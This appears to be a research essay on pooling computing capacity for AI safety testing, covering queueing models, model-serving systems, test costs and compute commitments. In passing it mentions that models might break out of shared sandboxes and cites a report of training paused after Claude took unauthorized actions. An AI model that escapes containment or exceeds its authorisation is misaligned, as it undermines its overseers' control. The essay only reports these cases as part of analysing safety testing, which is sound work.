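Pooling saves less capacity when more jobs are allowed to wait, but it also shortens the waits. At the 10% standard, jobs that wait do so for an average of one eighth of a typical job's length in the pool, compared with one quarter in a separate group. If the pool kept all 45 servers, a smaller share of jobs would wait, and their waits would be even shorter. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) also emphasises that pooling can make a system more efficient and shorten its queues at the same time.

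Waiting has a similar effect in the example with normal demand. Suppose developers only need enough capacity to meet their total demand over each four-week period, and demand in one week is independent of demand in the next. The standard deviation of each developer's average weekly demand then falls from 60 to 30. Separate reserves need 849 units instead of 1,198, and a pool of independent members needs 656 instead of 812. Waiting without pooling saves 349 units, slightly less than the 386 saved by pooling without waiting. Once developers can wait, pooling saves only another 193. Waiting helps less if campaigns last several weeks, because one busy week then tends to follow another.

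Pooling can also perform badly when demand exceeds capacity. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulates customers who decide whether to join a queue by weighing the value of the service against the average wait. Pooled queues did better in all 27 cases where demand was at or below capacity. Separate queues did better in 15 of the 18 cases where demand exceeded capacity, because too many customers joined the pooled queue and made it very long.

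### Long and short jobs in one queue

Pooling can lengthen waits even without overload if the members' jobs differ greatly in length. To put numbers on Smith and Whitt's two-server example, suppose one developer submits a test every hour on average, each taking about half an hour, and another submits a test about every 1,000 hours, each taking about 500 hours. With separate servers, each server is busy half the time, and each developer has an average of one test running or waiting.

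Now both developers share the two servers, and tests run in order of arrival. When a long test starts, there is a one-in-three chance that another long test arrives before it finishes. The two long tests then occupy both servers for an average of 250 hours, while about 250 short tests queue behind them. If the long tests were rarer but proportionately longer, even more short tests would queue. The average delay in the pool can therefore grow without limit while the average number of tests in each separate system stays the same.

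Whether pooling helps also depends on whether the developers count lost jobs or lost server time. If they turn jobs away instead of letting them queue, mixing long and short jobs can increase the number of jobs lost, because a few long jobs block many short ones. But Smith and Whitt show that pooling never increases the total work lost, measured in server time. A developer that needs hundreds of quick checks might therefore get fewer of them done with pooling, even as the pool completes more hours of testing.

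Moderate differences in job length are less of a problem. A Bell Labs paper, *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988), calculates how many servers are needed to meet each group's delay target and finds that sharing is efficient as long as job lengths don't differ too much. Pools can also pause long jobs when short ones arrive, or reserve some servers for short jobs.

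Modern AI systems have a related problem with memory. According to *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), an Nvidia A100 chip with 80 GB of memory can handle 128 requests at once if each has at most 8,192 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If it has to allow for 65,536 tokens per request, it can handle only 16. *FleetOpt* (2026) calculates that, for one mix of requests dominated by AI agents, sending long and short requests to different groups of chips would reduce the number needed from 2,397 identically configured chips to 2,266, a saving of about 5%. Several developers could still share both groups, so dividing a pool by type of job does not require a separate reserve for each developer.

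### Choosing a service standard

A 1% standard can have several meanings. Iversen (2015), a handbook on telephone and data traffic, points out that callers judge a network by the share of their calls that fail, while its operator looks at the share of time when all lines are busy. The two figures can differ considerably. In the on-off example with independent demands, a pool of 300 units runs short in 0.67% of weeks. But a developer encounters a shortage in 2.7% of the weeks when it tests, because its own demand makes a shortage more likely. If the 1% standard applies to the weeks when a developer tests instead of all weeks, the pool needs 400 units.

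The comparison also depends on which failure the developers want to keep equally rare. A shortage in a separate reserve affects one developer, but a shortage in a pool can affect all of them. For the five developers with independent, normal demand, the results are:

| What the developers hold fixed | Separate reserves | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each reserve runs short in 1% of weeks | 1,198 units | 812 units |
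| At least one developer runs short in 1% of weeks | 1,363 units | 812 units |
| All five run short together as rarely as with separate reserves of 1,198 units | 1,198 units | 1,353 units |

Pooling looks better in the middle row because five separate reserves that each fail in 1% of weeks produce a shortage somewhere in almost 5% of weeks. The last row reverses the result because, with independent demands, all five separate reserves would fail in the same week only once in 10 billion weeks, and a pool whose shortages affect everyone would need an enormous margin to match that. A bell curve is unreliable for such rare events, and a common shock would make simultaneous failures of separate reserves far more likely. Even so, pooling saves capacity partly by accepting a small chance that every developer runs short at once.

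A shortage in the pool can be smaller for each member than a shortage in a separate reserve. Under the 1% standard, the average shortage is about 45 units in the pool and 20 units in a separate reserve. If the five members divide the pool's shortage equally, each lacks about 9 units instead of 20. This helps if tests can run more slowly on fewer chips. If every test needs its full allocation to run at all, even a small shortage divided this way could stop all five campaigns.

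A stricter standard can make pooling more or less valuable. With normal demand, tightening the standard from 1% to 0.1% of weeks raises the saving from 386 units to about 510, because the separate reserves have to grow by more in total than the pool does. With on-off demand, the same change reduces the saving from 200 units to 100, because each separate reserve already covers its owner's highest possible demand, so only the pool has to grow. Demand also had a fixed maximum in the two-developer example at the start, where a stricter standard eliminated the saving.

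A pool can meet a lax standard without covering common shocks. In the example where all five developers need capacity together in 2% of weeks, a pool of 300 units runs short in about 2.5% of weeks. It meets a standard that allows shortages in 3% of weeks, even though it can supply only 60% of the demand in each shock week. A useful standard would therefore limit the size of shortages as well as their frequency.

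In inventory models, if being one unit short costs *p* and holding one unit too many costs *h*, the best probability of having enough is *p*/(*p* + *h*). A 1% chance of running short is therefore the right standard if a missing unit costs 99 times as much as an idle one. A developer could estimate the cost of delaying a release, but if it released a model with less testing instead, some of the cost could fall on the public. The developer might then choose a laxer standard than the public would want.

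Developers can reduce the risk of a simultaneous failure by pooling only part of their capacity. In the on-off example with independent demands, each could keep 40 units and draw the other 60 from a pool of 180. The total would be 380 units, compared with 300 for full pooling and 500 for separate reserves. If the pool were unavailable, each developer would still have its own 40 units. Partial pooling can also shorten queues. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes an earlier result for large systems in which sharing even a small fraction of total capacity prevents most of the growth in queues as the servers approach full use.

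## Can testing capacity be shared between developers as electricity can?

The formulas for pooling treat all units of capacity as interchangeable, which is nearly true of electricity. Several companies have also made AI chips largely interchangeable, but each did this only for models and machines it controlled.

### Chips that serve many models

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *AlpaServe*. Their simplest experiment used two models and two chips, each with room for only one model. Usually, each model gets its own chip. AlpaServe instead splits both models in half and puts one half of each on each chip, so a burst of requests for one model can use both chips. Splitting a model slows each request a little, but the average response time still fell from 0.70 to 0.55 seconds because requests spent less time queueing. With burstier demand, responses were 1.9 times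 as fast.

AlpaServe's main tests used records of small programs that customers had run on Microsoft's cloud, because the researchers knew of no public record of real requests to AI models. Systems that kept each model whole needed up to 2.3 times as many chips as AlpaServe. This advantage shrank as the chips approached full load and when requests could wait longer, much as queueing theory predicts.

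Alibaba's Aegaeon achieved a larger saving with real demand. According to Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of its 30,000 chips. One remedy is to give chips only to models that are answering a request at that moment. If each of *M* models receives λ requests a second and each request takes *T* seconds, the average number of busy models is:

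M(1 − e^(−λT))

If 100 models each receive one request every 27 seconds, and each request takes about 17 seconds, 47 models are busy at once. Little more than two models can therefore share a chip. Aegaeon lets more models share one by switching between them partway through an answer, fast enough that the text still reaches the user on time.

In production, Aegaeon served 47 rarely used models with 213 chips instead of 1,192, a reduction of 82%. That figure depends heavily on how many chips Alibaba had previously assigned to each model. The 28 smaller models need one chip each and the 19 larger ones need four, so one copy of every model needs 104 chips. Nearly 1,100 of the original chips were therefore running extra copies for busy periods and breakdowns, and pooling cut these to about 110. Tight deadlines also reduce the benefit. When the researchers cut the permitted response times to a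 fifth, Aegaeon no longer outperformed a simpler system that keeps two models on a chip permanently.

*Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It studied requests to two hosting companies and to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. On average, between 23% and 50% of the models were active at any one time, and the active group changed at least 54 times an hour. By moving memory between models as demand shifted, the paper's system cut costs by up to about half while responding just as punctually. Companies already use its memory-sharing software on more than 10,000 chips.

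Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, replayed a week of demand on 1,100 chips at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. They calculated that other work could use about 38% of the chips' time if an idle model could return to service within about five seconds of a new request, but less than 8% if the return took four minutes. Both figures are upper limits, because they assumed that borrowers always have work waiting and ignored restrictions on which chips can work together.

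### Switching models and keeping jobs apart

Most of the switching delay comes from loading a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *JointServe* (2026) puts the minimum delay for a small model with 7 billion weights at 0.63 seconds, if the weights are already in the computer's ordinary memory. A standard reload, which reads them from disk and restarts the software, takes 68 seconds. *Talaria* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical switch time of 1.5 seconds for models with more than 100 billion weights, each spread over eight chips.

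These delays matter much more to a chatbot's customers than to a safety tester. If a test campaign kept the same chips for a week, a four-minute start would use 0.04% of that time. Switching would take up a large share of the time only if the pool alternated rapidly between developers' models, making sharing what Meng and colleagues call a "throughput tax".

Tests of AI agents are poorly suited to rapidly switching chips between models. In the software tasks that Meng and colleagues recorded, an agent typically called its model 11 times, with gaps of 0.39 seconds while it used other tools. If another model takes over the chips during a gap and the session's working memory is lost, the first model has to reprocess everything so far, which takes about 4.3 seconds for a typical session. A pool would do better to let each agent test keep its chips until it finishes.

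A shared reserve must also isolate jobs from different companies. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the main trade-off within a single chip. Hardware partitions isolate jobs strictly but are slow to resize, while software sharing fits more work onto the chip but lets jobs compete for memory and delay each other unpredictably. Competitors would probably insist on separate machines, which would waste little capacity in a large campaign because it can fill whole machines.

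### Large developers already pool internally

The most serious objection to sharing a testing reserve is that a large developer may hardly need one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A testing campaign that needed 10,000 of them would take up only 0.6% of that fleet, and OpenAI could borrow them from training or from serving customers. The boundaries between these uses are also fading. According to Muppidi's *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, said that the company's models are essentially always in training.

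Developers that can borrow testing capacity from their own training runs can eliminate the saving from a pool. In the earlier example with five developers and normally distributed demand, separate reserves needed 1,198 units, including 698 of headroom, and a pool needed 812 if its members' demands were independent. If each developer can take its headroom from its own training runs, the five need only 500 dedicated units in total. The pool would then need 312 more dedicated units than separate reserves, which would be worthwhile only if its members valued uninterrupted training enough to pay for them.

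Borrowing idle chips also means frequent interruptions. At Ant Group, more than half of the idle time came in stretches of over an hour, but the typical stretch lasted only about a minute. The company reclaimed each chip for customers' requests about 99 times a day, so a long test would need a way to pause. In a four-hour trial, Shi and colleagues found that pausing the borrower's work and resuming it later produced 22% more output than restarting interrupted requests from the beginning.

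Owning many chips also does not guarantee that they can be moved to where they are needed. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster whose 219 chips were divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Jobs queued because their group had reached its quota, even though the cluster used only 19.8% of its chips' computing power on average. Developers may not control some of the capacity that runs their models. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI may be unable to redirect that capacity to research. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity is up to about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's fleet.

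Flexible allocation can also work against testing. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) reports that ten current and former employees said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Criddle doesn't say that safety testing lost chips, but a product team that can lend chips to testers can usually take them back. A large developer's testers may lack a guaranteed claim on existing chips, which the company can grant without a shared pool.

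Pooling makes more sense for small developers, which have no large training fleet to borrow from. In the earlier example with one large developer and four small ones, the small ones needed 186 units of headroom on their own but added only 8 to the pool. But their realistic alternative is to rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, which already averages demand across many customers. A testing pool would have to offer something better, such as guaranteed access in a busy week.

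Outside evaluators could also benefit from pooling, and they already do some of it. An evaluator that tests one company's model in March and another's in May uses the same staff, software and servers for both. Several small evaluators could extend this by sharing the machines that run their attacks and score the results.

Even a large developer can run out of spare chips, for example when a big training run coincides with heavy customer demand. A pool would then let it run safety tests without interrupting valuable work, but only if other members had chips free in the same weeks.

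### Which parts of a test campaign can move

A campaign uses several kinds of capacity, and some are much more fungible than others.

| Part of the campaign | Could members share it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tested model | Rarely | Secret weights and different chips |
| Attacking and grading models | Mostly | Some attacks need the tested model's internals |
| Sandboxes and cyber ranges | Mostly | A model might break out |
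| Secure premises | Partly | Clearances and separation between users |
| Specialist staff | Partly | Limited hours and confidential knowledge |

Attacking models write prompts intended to provoke harmful behaviour, and grading models judge the answers. Neither has to come from the company whose model is being tested. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could do both jobs on shared chips for every member. But attacks guided by signals from inside the tested model have to run where those signals are available. Shared machines would also need strong protection, because the answers they process could include dangerous instructions or reveal what an unreleased model can do.

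A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which an AI agent can act without affecting real systems, and a cyber range is a simulated network for it to attack. Both can run on ordinary processors and exchange only commands and results with the model. If using a distant data centre added a tenth of a second to each exchange, an agent task with 11 model calls would take about one second longer, so the sandbox and the model do not need to be in the same building. Containment is a bigger worry than delay, because a model that escaped from a shared range might reach another developer's tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during safety testing.

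Secure premises can host different developers in turn, but chips that have handled classified material would be hard to return to ordinary work. A pool would probably need a separate classified section with its own spare capacity.

Specialists can move between companies more easily than model weights can, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently pass on knowledge about one company's systems to another. Developers also need their own staff to set up secure access and supervise visitors, and a shared pool could not supply those people.

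### Why closed models stay on their developers' machines

Running the tested model is the hardest part to share, partly because developers use different chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia. Anthropic divides its work among Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and one version of Trainium probably made up about half of its fleet, measured by power, at the end of 2025. OpenAI is also diversifying, and Tom's Hardware lists deals for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 750 megawatts of Cerebras chips, and preliminary terms with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom chips. Software written for one type of chip usually needs adapting before it runs well on another. A pool with several types of chip would therefore behave partly like several smaller pools, and demand would average out less in each.

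Secrecy is the other reason. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a developer that sends them to a competitor's data centre is trusting the competitor with its most valuable product. However, "the developer's own machines" may be rented. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Anthropic even rents from Google, the parent of its rival Google DeepMind. Developers are evidently willing to keep weights on someone else's hardware if they trust the contract and the security. A pool run by a neutral cloud company could in principle offer similar terms, although an unreleased model is more sensitive than one already on sale.

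The usual solution for outside evaluators is to give them access to the model without moving its weights. *Expanding External Access* sorts this access into three levels. At the first, evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The second also lets them see the probabilities the model assigns to each word and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. At the third, they can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

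Deeper access increases the risk that someone will steal or reconstruct the weights. The paper suggests controlling this risk with restricted connections to the developer's servers or visits to its premises, both of which keep the computing with the developer. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that hide data even from the machine's operator, might eventually let a closed model run elsewhere. But such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations. Deeper access can also somewhat reduce the need for chips, because evaluators who can see the model's probabilities need fewer repeated samples to get a statistically reliable result.

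Short deadlines increase the capacity needed. The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about one week. Completing 20 days' worth of computing in five requires four times as many chips. If the developer provides no extra chips, evaluators can do only a quarter of the work.

By July 2026, some testers had days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its cap on requests prevented large or thorough evaluations. Sharing the connection doesn't reduce the capacity needed, because the testers all use it in the same few days before a release. If four testers each need 25 units of capacity that week, it has to supply 100, as much as four separate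 connections. A shared reserve elsewhere could run the testers' own attacks and sandboxes, but only the developer can raise the cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary.

### A little flexibility in a long chain

A pool doesn't need every chip to serve every developer. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, studied how many different cars each plant should be able to build. They simulated ten products and ten plants. Each plant could build 100 units, and demand for each product averaged 100 but varied widely and independently.

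| Arrangement | Average sales | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one product | 853 units | None |
| Plants paired, with each pair sharing two products | 896 units | 43% |
| Each plant builds two products, linked in one closed chain | 950 units | 96% |
| Every plant builds every product | 954 units | 100% |

In the chain, plant 1 shares a product with plant 2, plant 2 shares another with plant 3, and so on until plant 10 connects back to plant 1. If demand for one product rises, the plants that make it pass some of their other work to their neighbours, which pass on work in turn until some reaches a plant with spare capacity. The paired plants have as many links, but one pair cannot use another's spare capacity. The link that closes the chain also matters, since average sales without it were 929 units.

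The same idea can reduce the capacity developers need. In the earlier on-off example, each of five developers needs 100 units in 20% of weeks, independently of the others. Suppose there are five testing sites, and developer A can use sites 1 and 2, B can use 2 and 3, and so on to E, which can use 5 and 1. The most demanding case that the 1% standard has to cover is three neighbouring developers testing at once. They need 300 units but can reach only four sites, so each site needs 75 units and the five sites need 375.

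| Arrangement | Total capacity | Extra access arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reserves | 500 units | 0 |
| Two pairs and one developer alone | 500 units | 4 |
| One closed chain | 375 units | 5 |
| Full pool across all sites | 300 units | 20 |

Pairing saves nothing because both members of a pair test in the same week 4% of the time, which is above the 1% limit. The chain saves 125 units, compared with 200 for a full pool. This is a smaller share of the full pool's saving than in the factory example, partly because Jordan and Graves measured average sales, whereas any shortage is a failure under a 1% standard. Each campaign must also be able to run at two sites at once, since no site can supply 100 units alone. Positive correlation between demands reduces the benefit, as Jordan and Graves found, and the common shock from the earlier example would raise the requirement to 500 units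 again.

*Flexible Queueing Architectures* (2015) also reaches an encouraging conclusion about very limited flexibility, but its result is for large systems with carefully chosen links and scheduling rules. There are too few frontier developers for the result to apply directly.

Existing rental contracts form parts of a chain. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave, a cloud company, as a supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic also rents from Google. If OpenAI needed more capacity for a campaign, Anthropic could in principle move some work from CoreWeave to Google, which would free CoreWeave chips for OpenAI without OpenAI using Google's chips. Long contracts and different software make such a swap difficult at short notice, but neither developer would have to give its weights to the other.

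In a realistic partial pool, developers might therefore share the machines that run attacks, grading and sandboxes, while each keeps enough capacity to run its own model and guarantees testers a share of that capacity. Suppose that running the model takes 60 of the 100 units in each campaign. The five developers would keep 300 units between them and share a pool of 120 for everything else. The total of 420 is 16% below separate reserves, compared with 40% for a full pool. If the sites formed a closed chain and each developer could also run its model at one neighbouring site, the 300 units would fall to 225 and the total to 345.

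## How much capacity does safety testing use?

No developer has published how much computing its safety tests use. Prices from outside evaluators give a rough idea. A broad set of automated tests costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the tester's choices can raise that total several hundredfold.

### Why a test has no fixed size

An AI agent works on a task in steps, and the tester decides when to stop it, usually by limiting how many tokens it can process. A higher limit can change the result. *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in short hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens.

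The token limit has an even larger effect on a model's estimated time horizon. AISI measures this as the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one exercise, models had to attack a simulated network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

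It is hard to say when a limit is high enough. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), all ten models compared on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Scores on other tests level off much sooner. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points.

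Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the hacking tests, proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first, because a higher token limit lets more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts with little chance of success. Stopping at the lowest point is economical, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities may need to go further because a wealthy attacker could afford to.

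### What the runs cost

A single run is usually cheap. In March 2026, AISI put the average cost of a hacking attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum below $60. Most of the expense comes from the number of runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each run cost less than $2, but doing each one eight times would bring the total to about $320,000. Repeats can change the result a great deal. On one customer-service test, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed all eight times.

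Some later figures are higher. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, cites an average cost of $27.10 per attempt by GPT-6 Astra at the Embodied First Exam. It also covers a study in which 1,800 robot-control runs with six models cost $4,936, or under $3 each. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of programming tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

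These are mostly tests of capability, and none of the figures includes human red-teamers or trials with human participants.

Testing can remain expensive even as the price of reaching a given score falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and processed more text. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of a given score becoming cheaper to reach. One model used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while another used only 5 million that December. A developer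 benefits from this when it repeats an old test, but it also has to run longer and harder tests on more capable models.

### An illustrative campaign

Suppose a test campaign has 500 tasks, with five attempts at each, up to 20 million tokens per attempt and a price of $1 per million tokens. This is an invented example, not an estimate of any developer's testing. Its cost is:

500 × 5 × 20 × $1 = $50,000

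The first three numbers are close to those of McFadyen and colleagues, whose seven benchmarks had 470 tasks and an average limit of about 19 million tokens. They made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The price comes from AISI's hacking tests, where a full attempt of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, or less than $1.20 per million.

That price is low because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts each reread token as one tenth of an ordinary input token, and each token the model writes as two ordinary input tokens. Multiplying the total number of tokens by an ordinary list price would therefore greatly overstate the cost. For example, at Anthropic's price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, a 50-million-token attempt would appear to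 cost $750.

The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time, then of combining the four changes that raise the cost. The last column assumes an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour, the rate used in the Hugging Face article.

| Campaign | Tokens | Cost | H100 chips needed for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 billion | $50,000 | 120 |
| 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 6.25 billion | $6,250 | 15 |
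| 100 million tokens per attempt | 250 billion | $250,000 | 600 |
| 40 attempts per task | 400 billion | $400,000 | 950 |
| 2,000 tasks | 200 billion | $200,000 | 480 |
| $5 per million tokens | 50 billion | $250,000 | 600 |
| All four increases together | 8 trillion | $40 million | 95,000 |

The effects of these choices multiply, so four moderate increases make the campaign 800 times as expensive. Testing several versions of the model, such as one with safeguards and one without, would multiply the cost again. But many attempts end before they reach the limit, which lowers the cost. The prices also include the seller's profit, so a developer using its own chips would probably pay less.

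The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The base case costs at most 0.1% of that, and the largest campaign costs 40% to 80%. Current training runs may cost much more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the base case equals about 40 seconds of the company's spending, and the largest campaign equals about nine hours.

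The largest campaign would still need 95,000 chips at once, about 5% of the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Spreading the work over four weeks would reduce the need to about 24,000 chips.

### Who would notice the saving

If real campaigns resemble the base case, a frontier developer has little reason to join a pool, because even eliminating its entire reserve of 120 chips might not save enough to cover the cost of negotiating the agreement. If the reserve were 95,000 chips, the saving would be worth pursuing unless the developer could borrow the chips from its own training runs.

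A small saving could matter much more to evaluators with fixed budgets. Suppose five evaluators each rent 100 H100 chips all year but use them in only 20% of weeks, independently of one another. As in the earlier on-off example, a pool of 300 chips could replace the 500 and still meet a 1% service standard. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the evaluators would save about $4.4 million a year, which is enough for almost 90 base-case campaigns but is only what Anthropic spends on computing in about an hour.

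This saving applies only to chips that would otherwise stand idle. An evaluator that pays for each token has no idle chips, so pooling would not lower its bill.

Budgets already limit what outsiders can test. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on only fourteen problems because of its computing budget. Each system had five sessions per problem and up to 100 million tokens per session, so the comparison required up to 28 billion tokens. According to the Hugging Face article, academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

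### Are chips really the bottleneck?

For large developers, time, access and staff are often scarcer than chips. One reason is that extra chips allow more attempts at once but cannot make a long attempt much shorter. In MLE-Bench, for example, an agent gets 24 hours and one chip for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One round takes a day whether the developer has 75 chips or 750.

Some tests also have to wait for people outside the laboratory. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple phone app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had replied. People had to step in five times, mostly because of Apple's rules.

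Work can be delayed by a wait for staff even when chips are available. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some high-risk training remained on hold pending manual review or better monitoring tools. Safety tests that produce worrying results need the same kind of review. As described earlier, outside testers have struggled with short deadlines and a shared, capped connection to the model, and a separate pool of chips would not change either.

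However, a safety team can be short of chips even at a company that owns many. Quartz reported in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused a long-term safety team's requests for chips. Monitoring also competes for capacity, and OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A guaranteed internal allocation could fix a shortage of chips for safety work without a shared reserve.

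A shortage of chips therefore seems to be a common constraint for independent evaluators, and for developers' own safety teams when management prioritizes other work. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and doesn't show how often developers have delayed or shortened tests because they had too few chips.

### Running fewer tests by sharing results

Evaluators could also save capacity by reusing each other's results. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run largely the same tests. They usually publish only a final score, so the next group cannot reuse the detailed results. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, has created a standard format, Every Eval Ever, for sharing full results.

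If four groups each ran the base-case campaign, they would spend $200,000 in total, while running it once and sharing the results would cost $50,000. This saving comes from avoiding duplicate tests and is separate from the savings from pooling.

The article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This seems too strong, since the article also reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty can cut the cost of testing agents by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But that method was designed to preserve the ranking of models, whereas a safety test has to measure what a particular model can do, and the hardest tasks may be the most informative for that.

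Reusing test results also has limits, because results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, so relying on the earlier results would have understated the danger.

Testers may also repeat a test specifically to check its results independently. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that one of its test set-ups leaked data, and removed that set-up. Anyone who reused those results would have repeated the error. An auditor that accepts a developer's own results, even with complete records, has not checked them independently.

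Repeats that only measure chance variation are easier to share. If four groups use the same set-up, run each task twice and publish every attempt, each group gets results from eight attempts per task while using capacity for only two.

### Promises of computing for safety

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team was central to the work, which was to take four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received that computing power, according to people familiar with its work. One source told Fortune that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded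 the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

OpenAI might argue that safety work by other teams also counted towards the promise, but it has not published figures that would settle the question. The promise was also for research, not for a testing reserve. It was based on the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023, so it would cover a shrinking share of the company's capacity as that capacity grew.

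In October 2026, Nvidia promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years to AI safety research in Britain. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* reports that the split among laboratories had not been decided. Several institutions will use this capacity, so it may eventually provide evidence about sharing, although research projects can usually wait longer than pre-release tests can.

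*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a larger commitment, with developers devoting a quarter of their computing to safety once models reach a certain level of capability. Those chips would have to come from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models two sources of chips for safety research. In the model, taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time. A reserve for safety testing would involve the same choice.

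### The missing record

The most useful evidence would be a developer's record of how many chips its tests used each week over several years. It would show average demand, peaks and how long tests waited, which all affect how large a pool needs to be. Comparing several developers' records would also show whether their peaks coincide.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the figures cover one week in July 2026 and divide computing use between AI development and safety research. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so its share does not measure the company's overall effort. Figures for a single week also cannot show peaks in use, and safety research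 includes much besides testing.

Better records appear feasible. Anthropic considers computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours, type of work and model for every job, and publish the totals. The log is meant for checking whether companies are slowing down capability research, but it could also include a category for safety tests.

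Companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety testing. Westover and Sheffield (2026) warn in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that companies might relabel their work to avoid limits on capability research. A test of hacking skill, for instance, can show that a model is dangerous and also help engineers make it better at hacking. If companies counted such tests differently, their records would not be comparable, and a shared reserve based on those records could be too large or too small.

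## Do developers need testing capacity at the same time?

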